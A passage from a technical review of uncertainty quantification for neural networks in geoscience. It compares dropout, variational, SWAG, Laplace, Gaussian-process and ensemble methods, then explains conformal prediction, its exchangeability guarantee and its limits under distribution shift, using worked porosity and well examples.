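Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) partly answer this objection in *Concrete Dropout* by learning the dropout rate during training. Gradient descent cannot adjust the rate through on/off switches, so they replaced each switch with a continuous variable whose values cluster near 0 and 1. One term in the training objective pushes each layer's rate towards 0.5, and the data push it lower as examples accumulate. They tested the method on a straight line with known noise of standard deviation 1. The learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The disagreement between the sampled networks shrank, and the estimated noise approached its true value.

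Searching for a dropout rate by trial and error requires a complete training run for each rate, which Mosser and Zabihi Naeini estimate takes days or weeks for a large seismic network. They instead used concrete dropout, which learns the rate during training, and ran the network 30 times per prediction on artificial surveys and ten times on real ones. However, with either kind of dropout, every sample is still a thinned copy of the same trained network, so the samples stay around a single minimum of the training loss.

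### Mean-field variational inference

*Variational inference* approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, trained to match it as closely as possible. In the *mean-field* version, each weight has its own independent Gaussian. Training learns a mean and a variance for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. For each prediction, the analyst draws several sets of weights and averages the resulting outputs.

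The mean-field assumption that weights are independent can make the error bars far too small. Suppose a model has two weights, each with a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data fix their sum to within 0.1 but give no information about their difference. If one weight is higher, the other must be lower, and independent Gaussians cannot represent that correlation. The best mean-field fit gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.10, although the correct figure is 0.71. The stated uncertainty is slightly too large for predictions that depend on the sum, but for those that depend on the difference it is 0.14 instead of 1.41. The error is therefore worst on inputs unlike the training data.

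Gillis and Trappenberg note that the usual variational methods settle around a single valley in the loss landscape. Maddox and colleagues report that these methods are hard to train on large networks.

### SWAG and the Laplace approximation

Two further methods fit a Gaussian around one trained network. *SWAG* (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which Maddox and colleagues introduced, uses the path that training takes. After ordinary training, the analyst keeps going with a high, constant step size, so the weights wander around the valley instead of settling. About once per pass through the data, the program records them. If one weight takes the values 1.0, 1.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.1, its average is 1.1 and its variance is 0.04, so the simplest version of SWAG draws it from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. The full version also keeps the last *K* deviations from the average, which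 capture how weights move together. The Gaussian is

$$N\!\left(\bar{w},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_{diag} + \Sigma_{low\text{-}rank}\right)\right)$$

where the first variance term comes from the individual weights and the second from the stored deviations. Storage is about *K* + 2 copies of the network. Many networks also need a fresh pass through training data for every sample, to update their internal averages.

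Earlier theory gave conditions under which the path of training would resemble a posterior, but Maddox and colleagues showed that deep networks do not meet them. They relied instead on measurements, and found that the posterior within one valley was close to a Gaussian along the directions they examined and that SWAG matched its shape well.

The *Laplace approximation* uses the curvature of the loss at the trained weights to estimate their uncertainty. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves, the data have determined that weight well. For a single weight with curvature *h*, the standard deviation is 1/√*h*. A weight that can move by 0.2 before the total loss rises by 0.5 has a curvature of 25 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Software such as *laplax* (2025) can apply the method to a trained network without retraining.

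The full curvature matrix for ten million weights has 10¹⁴ entries, so analysts ignore most of the interactions between weights or apply the method to the last layer only. The last-layer version treats the weights in earlier layers as certain. If those layers turn an unfamiliar input into the same internal values as a familiar one, both inputs get the same error bar.

| Method | Training | Random part at prediction | Cost relative to one ordinary network | Region explored |
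|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | *M* separate networks, often 5 | None | *M* times training, storage and prediction | One point in each of several valleys |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | Which units are off | *T* times prediction | Thinned copies of one solution |
| Concrete dropout | One network plus a dropout rate per layer | Which units are off | *T* times prediction, with no search over rates | Thinned copies of one solution |
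| Mean-field variational inference | A mean and a variance for every weight | Every weight, independently | Twice the parameters, *T* times prediction | One valley, without links between weights |
| SWAG | One network, then extra steps at a high step size | Weights from a fitted Gaussian | About *K* + 2 copies in storage, *T* times prediction | The floor of one valley |
| Laplace approximation | One network, then its curvature | Weights from a Gaussian, or none if a formula does the averaging | Curvature calculation, then 1 to *T* times prediction | One valley, often for the last layer only |

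### Gaussian processes

Engineers had a way to put error bars on a fitted surface before deep learning. A *Gaussian process*, which mining geologists know as kriging, is a probability distribution over functions. The analyst chooses a covariance function *k*, which states how similar the answers at two inputs should be given the distance between them. With noise variance *σ²* and measurements at some known inputs, the variance of the function at a new input *x\** is

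$$Var(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^T (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

where *K* holds the covariances among the measured inputs and *k\** holds those between the measured inputs and the new one. The formula starts with the full prior variance and subtracts what the measurements explain.

Suppose we have an exact porosity measurement from one well. Before drilling, the standard deviation of porosity across the field was 5 points, and similarity fades with a length scale of 1 km under a squared-exponential covariance. The variance at distance *d* km from the well is then 25(1 − e^(−d²)). The standard deviation is zero at the well, 2.4 points at 500 metres, 4.0 at 1 km and almost exactly 5, its value before drilling, at 3 km. The measured porosity does not appear in the formula, so the width of the uncertainty interval depends only on the chosen covariance and the positions of the wells. If the true length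 scale is 300 metres, the interval at 500 metres is too narrow.

Gal and Ghahramani compared this behaviour with that of dropout networks. They trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa and predicted beyond the end of the record. An ordinary network predicted a clearly wrong value and gave no indication of uncertainty. The Gaussian process and a dropout network with ReLU units (which output zero or a value that grows without limit) also missed the yearly cycle, but their uncertainty grew with distance from the data. In a dropout network with tanh units, whose output levels off, the uncertainty stayed bounded. How far a dropout network's error bars widen away from the data therefore depends on the activation function, which most engineers choose for other reasons.

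The exact calculation for a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. It is easy with 1,000 measurements, but a million would take a billion times as long. One hybrid puts an approximate Gaussian process in the last layer of a network and constrains the other layers to keep distant inputs far apart. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, it matches a deep ensemble's calibration and ability to flag unfamiliar inputs, with nearly as little computation as a single network.

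### Entropy for classifiers

Networks that label each point as fault or no fault output probabilities, so analysts usually measure their uncertainty with *entropy*. For a fault probability *p*, this is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 0.5. The standard split is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

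where *p̄* is the average of the networks' probabilities. The last term, the *mutual information*, is whatever remains after subtracting the average entropy from the total. The table works it out for three sets of four networks. In every row the average fault probability is 50%.

| Fault probabilities from four networks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
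| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

In the first row, every network's prediction is uncertain, and more examples of the same type would probably not help. In the second, the predictions are confident but contradict each other, so more labelled examples might resolve the disagreement. The third row shows a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg describe. Two networks favour a fault and two do not, but only 12% of the total uncertainty counts as epistemic.

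*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists further faults in mutual information, such as not reaching its maximum under complete ignorance, and uses the variance of each class probability instead. For the third row, this raises the epistemic share only from 12% to 16%, so with two classes the choice of measure may matter less than the choice of networks.

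### When the networks agree and are wrong

Five networks with the same design, training examples and weight decay can make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrated this in *Position* with an artificial curve that has sharp wiggles and almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, regularisation (such as weight decay, which favours simple functions) kept a deep ensemble from learning the wiggles. The networks agreed with one another there, so the epistemic estimate was low even though their predictions were wrong. The aleatoric estimate was too high because the predicted variance included this error.

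In the porosity example, suppose all five networks predict 3 points too low in clay-rich sandstone, and the true noise variance is still 4. Training pushes the predicted variance towards 9 + 4 = 13. An interval with that variance may still have roughly the right coverage for rock like the training rock. But a company that trusts the split would conclude that all 13 is noise and that spending on better models or more data would not help, although a better model could reduce it by 9.

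Jiménez and colleagues also argue that an ensemble captures only part of the variation. Its networks differ in their random starts but share one data set, so their disagreement does not reflect how the answer would change if the company had sampled different wells. To measure the whole variation, they drew 20 data sets from the artificial curve and trained ten networks on each. The spread of these 200 networks exceeded the estimates from every method they tested, including an ordinary ten-network ensemble, dropout, and ensembles trained on resampled data.

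For safety-critical work, they advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound, checking for bias separately on held-out cases, and using several methods together. The experiment needs fresh data sets, which a field with 20 wells does not have. They suggest splitting a large real data set into separate parts as a substitute.

Bayesian researchers object that an ensemble's spread is not a proper posterior. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025), which studies models of interatomic forces, calls it a practical but heuristic measure. The usual reply, which Gillis and Trappenberg trace to Wilson and Izmailov, is that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average better than many formally Bayesian methods do because it covers several low-loss regions. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) makes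 the same point about mean-field methods. However, covering several regions does not protect against a bias they all share.

### Is the aleatoric-epistemic split reliable?

The variance formula always splits the total into two numbers, but critics doubt that they measure different things. Another paper titled *Position* (2025), on language-model agents, reviews tests that used each estimate for the task meant for the other. Aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, and epistemic estimates were about as good at predicting where human labellers disagreed. The paper adds that the split fails in theory even for a simple linear model, because the uncertainty of the fit depends on the noise.

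*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes another problem, *epistemic uncertainty collapse*, in which the epistemic estimate shrinks as the network grows, even if the training data are still too few or too different from the new cases. An operator who replaced a small fault detector with a large one could see the epistemic estimate fall without learning anything new about the field.

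Some authors would replace the framework that divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the decision and its associated loss should determine how uncertainty is measured. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) identifies many competing definitions and derives a version of the split from proper scoring rules.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble and aleatoric uncertainty from an ambiguity score that the model learns. Only the epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors. The two estimates also picked out different intermediate labels for the experimenters to correct. The aleatoric estimate matched human disagreement only when the training data recorded that disagreement. A seismic equivalent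 would need several interpreters to label the same sections, but most projects have only one set of labels.

Many decisions don't require separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Gou, Salberg and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties of Satellite-based Essential Climate Variables from Deep Learning*, accept that nobody can separate the two cleanly. They advise estimating the total as realistically as possible, because decision-makers need that most. For example, an operator who must keep pressure below a fracture limit can use the total alone. The split matters when a company is choosing between more data and a better instrument, but it is safer to test what the split suggests before spending money on it.

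### Do the methods still earn their cost?

Whether an ensemble takes more computing time than dropout depends on how often the network runs. Suppose training takes 24 hours and one pass over a seismic survey takes one hour. An ensemble of five networks takes 120 hours to train and five hours per survey. Dropout with 30 runs takes 24 hours to train and 30 hours per survey, so the ensemble takes less total time from the fourth survey on. If ten dropout runs are enough, the ensemble takes less total time only from the twentieth survey on.

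Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles the de facto gold standard, but they note that the advantage narrows once the single networks are properly calibrated. Comparisons with poorly calibrated single networks therefore overstate the gain. The two also cite *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) for the finding that much of the benefit is available with less computation. They recommend giving each method the same amount of computation, so that a single network could use as much as an ensemble of five.

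Methods that imitate ensembles with less computation have done less well than full ensembles. In BatchEnsemble, a popular one, all members share one set of weights, with small adjustments for each. Gillis and Trappenberg report a 2026 finding that these members compute nearly the same thing and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. In their own ratings, the only methods that match full ensembles on that task are single networks that measure an input's distance from the training data. They base those ratings mostly on photographs and partly on inference from a method's design.

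If a network takes a day to train, training five or ten copies costs little compared with drilling a well, so an ensemble is a sensible default. If it takes months, concrete dropout, SWAG or a last-layer Laplace approximation may be the only practical options. Neither approach guarantees that its raw uncertainty intervals will have the stated coverage, so the engineer should check them against held-out cases and, if necessary, rescale them with a method such as conformal prediction.

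## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and on what conditions?

Conformal prediction sets the width of a prediction interval from a model's errors on cases held out of training. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik proposed the first version in 1998. It needs only the model's outputs, so an engineer can apply it to an ensemble, a dropout network or an old empirical formula. If the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, the intervals have at least the stated coverage however poor the model is, but a poor model's intervals are wide.

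### The split conformal algorithm

Most users choose *split* conformal prediction, which has five steps:

1. Divide the known cases into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the model on the training set only, then leave it unchanged.
3. Give each of the *n* calibration cases a *score*, a number that grows as the prediction fits the true value worse. The simplest score is the absolute error.
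4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number *k*, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. Call this score *q̂*. If *k* is larger than *n*, set *q̂* to infinity.
5. For a new case, return every value whose score would be at most *q̂*.

With absolute errors, the interval is

$$C(x) = \bigl[f(x) - \hat q,\ f(x) + \hat q\bigr], \qquad \hat q = S_{(k)}, \quad k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

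where *f(x)* is the model's prediction and *S₍ₖ₎* is the *k*-th smallest score.

Suppose a company has trained a network to predict porosity and has held back 19 wells. The absolute errors at those wells, in percentage points, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3, 3.8, 4.6 and 7.1. For 90% intervals, *k* is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, so the half-width is the 18th smallest error, 4.6. If the network predicts 20% at a new well, the interval runs from 15.4 to 24.6%. For 95% intervals, *k* is 19 and the half-width is the largest error, 7.1, so one unusually large error sets the width of every interval.

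With only 18 calibration wells, a 95% interval would need the 19th smallest calibration error, because 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. Only 18 errors exist, so the method returns an infinite interval. This is called *abstention*, and it means the calibration set is too small for the stated level. A finite interval at level 1 − α needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases.

| Stated coverage | Fewest calibration wells for a finite interval | Error used with 19 wells | Half-width with 19 wells (points) |
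|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 16th smallest | 3.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 18th smallest | 4.6 |
| 95% | 19 | 19th smallest | 7.1 |
| 99% | 99 | None | Infinite |
| 99.9% | 999 | None | Infinite |

A company that drills five wells a year would need about 20 years to collect the 99 wells needed for a 99% interval, and it could not train the network on any of them.

### The proof from exchangeability

Cases are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. If the 19 calibration wells and the new well are exchangeable, and no two of their errors are equal, the new well's still unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list of errors.

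The true porosity falls outside the 90% interval only if the new error exceeds the 18th smallest calibration error. The new error then ranks 19th or 20th among the 20 errors, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. In general, the coverage is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is never below 1 − α. Ties can only raise it, and without ties it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(*n* + 1). The method abstains with 18 wells because an interval based on the largest of 18 errors has a coverage of 18/19, or 94.7%, which is below 95%.

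The argument does not assume a bell curve, a large sample or an accurate network. It requires the new well to be exchangeable with the others, meaning that nothing sets it apart from them. Including wells from the training set among the others would break this condition, because the network's errors on those wells are usually smaller. The wells need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives random draws without replacement from a fixed set as an example of exchangeable but dependent data.

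Split conformal prediction sets aside wells for calibration that could have improved the network. *Full* conformal prediction uses every well for both training and calibration, but it must retrain the network for each candidate value of the new porosity. If the analyst tries 100 values and each training run takes a day, one interval takes 100 days. This is why the split version is popular for neural networks.

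### Coverage on average

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. A company has only one calibration set, and the wells that happen to be in it fix the true coverage of every later interval. If the wells are independent draws and the scores have no ties, that coverage follows a known distribution:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\ l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

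With 19 calibration wells and 90% intervals, coverage averages exactly 90% over calibration sets, but it ranges from 77 to 98% for the central 90% of sets and falls below 80% for about one set in twelve. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage typically lies between 88 and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) recommend roughly that many cases for most purposes in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

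Coverage can meet its target on average over new cases and still be lower for some groups of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the intervals always contain the true value for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is still the promised 90%. Similarly, in a gas field, all the intervals that miss the true value could be for locations next to faults.

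An engineer would prefer *conditional* coverage, which means at least 90% at every possible input *x*:

$$\Pr\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every value of a continuous input, such as depth, without further assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α at every input, for every possible distribution, must include each possible answer with a probability of at least 1 − α at every input. For an unbounded quantity, a 90% interval is then infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A method that ignores the data could give the same guarantee by randomly returning all possible values 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

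The proof compares the real field with an imaginary one that is identical except that each well has a tiny probability ε of lying at exactly 2,140 metres and having an absurd porosity of 60%. Ordinary wells almost never lie at one exact depth, so practically every well at exactly 2,140 metres in the imaginary field has a porosity of 60%. Conditional coverage therefore requires the interval at that depth to include 60% at least nine times in ten. But the data from *n* wells would differ between the two fields with a probability of at most *n*ε, which can be as small as we like, so the method must include 60% at least nine times in ten in the real field too. The same argument applies to every other porosity and depth.

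The result applies to smooth fields as well as irregular ones, because a method that makes no assumptions about the field cannot rule out irregularities. A geologist who assumes that porosity changes gradually with depth can get a stronger guarantee, but that guarantee depends on the assumption.

### Separate calibration for groups

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage within groups because groups recur in the data, unlike exact depths. The method, called *Mondrian* conformal prediction, calibrates separately in each group. The analyst has to define the groups without looking at the calibration data.

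Suppose 11 of the 19 wells are in undisturbed rock and eight are near faults. A 90% interval for the undisturbed group uses the 11th-smallest error, which is the group's largest (0.9 × 12 = 10.8, rounded up to 11). The near-fault group would need its ninth-smallest error (0.9 × 9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9), but it has only eight, so the method can't give a finite interval there. Pooling the groups gives a finite interval near faults but doesn't guarantee 90% coverage there.

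Groups can also be based on the true label instead of the input. In the seismic volume with faults in 3% of its samples, a detector that always returns "no fault" is right for 97% of samples, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee while missing every fault. Calibrating separately on true fault samples and true background samples makes the returned set include "fault" for at least 90% of the real faults, by returning both labels wherever the network cannot tell them apart.

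If the analyst cannot name the groups in advance, a crude alternative is to ask for 99% coverage overall. This guarantees 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most a tenth of it. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this solution trivial, since it widens every interval alike. When the cases are wells, it also requires at least 99 of them for calibration.

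Real groups overlap, since a well can be both deep and near a fault. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, handle overlapping groups and partial membership by fitting one threshold that depends on all of a case's memberships. They assume independent cases from one distribution, and the coverage in each group is approximate. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the average number of calibration cases per group. With four wells per group, the error is 0.5 times a constant that they leave unspecified, and with 400 it is 0.05 times the same constant. The method is therefore better suited to large sets of simulations than to wells.

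### Scores that let the width vary

Using the absolute error as the score gives every well the same interval half-width, even if some rock is much harder to predict. Changing the score changes which cases get wide intervals, but the overall coverage guarantee stays the same.

A *normalised* score divides the error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, such as the standard deviation of an ensemble:

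$$s(x,y) = \frac{|y-f(x)|}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad C(x) = f(x) \pm \hat q\,\sigma(x)$$

The five-network ensemble in the porosity example predicted 20% with a standard deviation of 2.45 points. If its errors followed a bell curve with that spread, *q̂* for 90% intervals would be about 1.64. If the calibration wells give 2.2 instead, the ensemble was overconfident, and the corrected interval is 20 ± 5.4. At an easier well with a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval would be ± 3.3. Conformal prediction multiplies all the ensemble's error bars by the same factor, so it cannot correct their order. If the ensemble gives small error bars at the hardest wells, they will still be too small there after the correction, and the bars elsewhere will be too large.

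*Conformalised quantile regression* starts from a network that predicts the two ends of the interval directly. To learn the 95th percentile, for example, training uses the *pinball loss*, which charges 0.95 for each point by which the truth exceeds the prediction and 0.05 for each point by which it falls short. That loss is smallest when 95% of true values lie below the prediction. With *t_lo* and *t_hi* as the two predicted ends, the conformal score is

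$$s(x,y) = \max\{t_{lo}(x) - y,\ \ y - t_{hi}(x)\}$$

The score is positive when the true value is outside the predicted interval and negative when it is inside. If the network predicts 16 to 23% and the true value is 25%, the score is 2. If the true value is 20%, the score is −3. The calibrated interval moves both ends outwards by *q̂*, or inwards if *q̂* is negative. With a *q̂* of 0.8, the interval of 16 to 23% becomes 15.2 to 23.8%.

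Unlike the normalised interval, this one can be asymmetric, which suits quantities with a long upper tail, such as permeability. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer it where possible, because a standard deviation need not have a fixed relation to the percentiles of the true values. However, it requires training a network for the chosen coverage level, whereas a normalised score works with an existing ensemble.

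In classification, the conformal score can be one minus the network's softmax score for the correct class, and the result is a set of classes. Suppose the network gives a strong echo softmax scores of 0.60 for gas sand, 0.30 for coal and 0.10 for brine-filled sand, and *q̂* is 0.75. The set contains every class with a softmax score of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which here means gas sand and coal. A drilling team learns more from that set than from "gas sand, 60%", provided that the calibration examples resemble the prospect.

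### Conformal risk control

Sometimes the costly error is not a value outside an interval. A team mapping faults may care about the share of a fault's area that the network misses. *Conformal risk control* guarantees the average of such a loss, as long as the loss has an upper limit *B* and can only fall as the prediction grows more cautious. The analyst picks the least cautious threshold at which the average loss on the calibration cases is at most

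$$\alpha - \frac{B-\alpha}{n}$$

To keep the average missed share of faults at or below 10% with *B* = 1, the average on 1,000 calibration surveys must be 9.91% or less. With 19 surveys it must be 5.3% or less, and with nine it must be zero. Angelopoulos and Bates apply the method to images of gut polyps, where the loss is the share of each polyp that the network misses. The guarantee covers the average loss, so the network can still miss far more than 10% of the faults in some surveys. Lowering the threshold also raises false alarms, which this guarantee does not limit.

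### Intervals for whole fields

A *neural operator* is a network that takes a whole field as input, such as a map of permeability, and returns another, such as the pressure throughout a reservoir. An error band for a map with 10,000 cells can come with several different kinds of guarantee.

*Cellwise* calibration pools the errors from every cell of every calibration run. It guarantees that 90% of all cells are covered on average over runs. This could mean that every map has 10% of its cells outside the band, or that nine maps in ten are entirely inside the band and the tenth is entirely outside it. *Simultaneous* calibration uses the largest error in each map as that map's score. The band then contains the entire true field in 90% of runs, but its width depends on the worst cell in each map.

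Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, divide the error in each cell by a second network's estimate of that error. The map's score is the smallest multiplier of the estimated errors that would cover a chosen share of its cells. Suppose a map has ten cells, with ratios of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 3.0. Its simultaneous score, which covers every cell, is 3.0. If one cell in ten may fall outside, the score is 1.3, so the band can be less than half as wide. With that allowance, the method guarantees that at least 90% of the cells are covered in at least 90% of runs. An earlier method with the same aim, UQNO, added a safety margin that is valid only for randomly placed evaluation points, but simulators mostly use regular grids. In tests on flow through porous rock and on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion,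 Stent and Boullé kept the target coverage with consistently narrower bands.

The cells left outside the band could be the ones around the injection well, where the pressure comes closest to the fracture limit. The proof in Stent and Boullé works for any set of cells and any weighting of them, so an operator can calibrate on the cells below the caprock alone. Either way, each run provides one score, so 19 runs of 10,000 cells give 19 calibration scores, not 190,000, and a 95% guarantee uses the largest of them. The band describes the distance to the simulator's answer, so it does not include the simulator's own error.

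### Why a new well or survey breaks the condition

The same counting applies to the thousands of readings taken in each well. Readings from one well share rock, drilling fluid and tool, so swapping a reading from well A with one from well B would change the joint probability of the readings. They are therefore not exchangeable, even if an analyst calibrates on a random tenth of them.

Suppose a network's porosity error has two parts, one shared by all readings in a well, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and one that varies between readings, with a standard deviation of 1 point. In the wells it trained on, the network has learned the shared part, so only the second part remains. If both parts follow a bell curve, calibrating on held-out readings from those wells gives 90% intervals of ± 1.6 points. Across new wells, the total standard deviation is √(9 + 1), or 3.2 points, and the intervals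 cover only about 40% of the readings. Calibrating on more readings from the old wells would not correct the width, because those readings don't include the shared error.

The analyst can fix this by holding out whole wells and giving each a single score, such as the error that 90% of its readings stay below. The same reasoning applies to seismic surveys, because wells in the same survey share a sound source, frequency band, noise and processing, all of which differ between surveys. To cover a new survey with a 95% guarantee, the analyst needs at least 19 earlier surveys, and the new one must be exchangeable with them.

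Whole wells may not be exchangeable either. Companies usually drill their best prospects first, so the next well is likely to be in poorer or less familiar rock. Choosing the calibration wells at random makes them exchangeable with the other existing wells, but not with the next one.

*Localised* conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. In a field, an analyst could weight wells by distance. This suits errors that change slowly from place to place, but it quickly reduces the effective number of calibration wells. If three of the 19 wells are close and count fully, and the other 16 count a tenth each, their total weight is 4.6. Adding the new well's own weight of 1 brings the total to 5.6, of which the new well makes up 18%. The standard weighted calculation gives a finite 90% interval only if that share is at most 10%, so here it gives no finite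 interval.

Another approach assumes that only some reorderings leave the data's distribution unchanged. For example, an analyst may accept swapping whole wells but not swapping readings between them. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) develops this idea of symmetry for structured data, and notes that no earlier method gave guarantees close to conditional coverage for a broad class of such data. A geologist has to judge whether the assumed symmetry holds.

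### Weighting for covariate shift

*Covariate shift* means that the inputs change while the relation between input and answer stays the same. A new field may have more deep wells, for instance, while rock at a given depth and impedance behaves as before. *Weighted* conformal prediction corrects for this by giving each calibration case the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability density of } x \text{ in the new conditions}}{\text{probability density of } x \text{ in the calibration conditions}}$$

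and taking the percentile of the weighted scores.

Suppose 80% of the calibration wells are shallow and 20% are deep, and the new field has the reverse mix. Each deep well gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each shallow well a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With 100 calibration wells, the weights sum to 100. A new deep well adds 4, so its share is 4/104, or just under 4%. A 90% interval is finite because this share is below 10%. With 20 calibration wells, the weights sum to 20 and a new deep well's share is 4/24, or 17%. The method then gives no finite 90% interval for deep wells, which are most of the new field.

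Unequal weights also make the calibration set behave like a smaller one. Its *effective sample size* is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 100 wells this is about 31, so coverage varies from one calibration set to another as much as it would with 31 equally weighted wells.

The guarantee is exact only if the weights are exact. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, point out that it is lost when the weights are estimated, and that the estimates become extreme where new cases have few counterparts in the calibration set. Their method chooses weights below a fixed cap that make the calibration inputs resemble the new ones as closely as possible. A selective version excludes new cases that lack similar calibration cases, so its coverage applies only to the cases it keeps. In tests on predicting molecular properties, the method more than halved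 the gap between stated and actual coverage compared with existing approaches.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues also bound that gap. One part of the bound measures the remaining mismatch between the two sets of inputs, and another shrinks as the effective sample size grows. For a bound that holds with 90% probability, the second part is about 6.1 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. At 31 wells it exceeds 1, which makes the bound uninformative, and it falls to 10 percentage points only at about 3,700. The actual gap may be much smaller, but the bound can't establish that for a field with a few dozen wells.

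At both In Salah and Pohang, the problem came from a structure that the available inputs did not describe. Reweighting known sites would not have helped, because the relation between input and output was different at these two sites, which statisticians call *concept shift*.

### Bounds for other kinds of shift

Nobody can guarantee coverage for an arbitrary new site, so recent theory asks how far coverage can fall if the new conditions differ from the old by a limited amount. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound for gradual drift:

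$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - 2\sum_i \tilde w_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here *w̃ᵢ* is the normalised weight of calibration case *i*, and *εᵢ* is the *total variation distance* between that case's distribution and the new case's, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. If 19 equally weighted wells are each at a distance of 0.1 from the new well, the guaranteed coverage of 90% intervals drops to 71%. Giving older or less similar wells smaller weights tightens the bound, but the distances are never known exactly.

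Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use a different distance, which measures how far the scores have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one:

$$\text{coverage gap} \le \sqrt{2L\,W}$$

*W* is that distance and *L* is the highest probability density of the calibration scores. They split *W* into a part from covariate shift, which weighting can reduce, and a part from concept shift, which they reduce during training. The bound is loose when *W* is small. For example, if pressure errors have a maximum density of 0.5 per MPa, an average movement of 0.02 MPa already allows a gap of 14 points. On six data sets, their method reduced the gap to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those from a method that prepares for the worst case. They assume that the new conditions are an unknown mixture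 of the training sources. A new gas field that mixes the rock types of five earlier fields could meet that assumption. The In Salah site could not have met it if all the training sites had been as permeable as Sleipner.

Some newer methods use unlabelled data from the new site, which would suit seismic work because a company has the whole new survey long before it has a well. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, bound the coverage gap without any labels from the new site. They can do this because a classifier's score can be computed for every possible label, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. The approach could work for fault or no fault, but not directly for porosity, which is continuous. Their main bound averages the gap over all coverage levels from 0 to 100%, whereas an engineer usually needs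 one level. They can also bound the gap at a single level, but found that version less useful for choosing weights.

*Pseudo-calibration* treats the network's own classifications at the new site as true labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, derive a lower limit on coverage from the classifier's loss on the old data and the size of the shift. They assume that the inputs in each class move only a bounded distance. On standard datasets of small images, their refined version recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger prediction sets. If a network confidently mistakes noise in a new survey for faults, pseudo-calibration counts the mistake as correct, and only the assumed bound on the shift rules that case out.

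*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) extends the theory from intervals to full predictive distributions and allows for uncertainty in the weights. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists *distributionally robust* methods, which aim to keep coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. The analyst has to choose that distance. If it is too small to include the new site, the guarantee does not apply there, and if it is large, the intervals may be too wide to use. *Online* methods instead update the interval width as outcomes arrive, but they need frequent outcomes, which a storage site does not provide.

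## How well do the methods work on seismic data?
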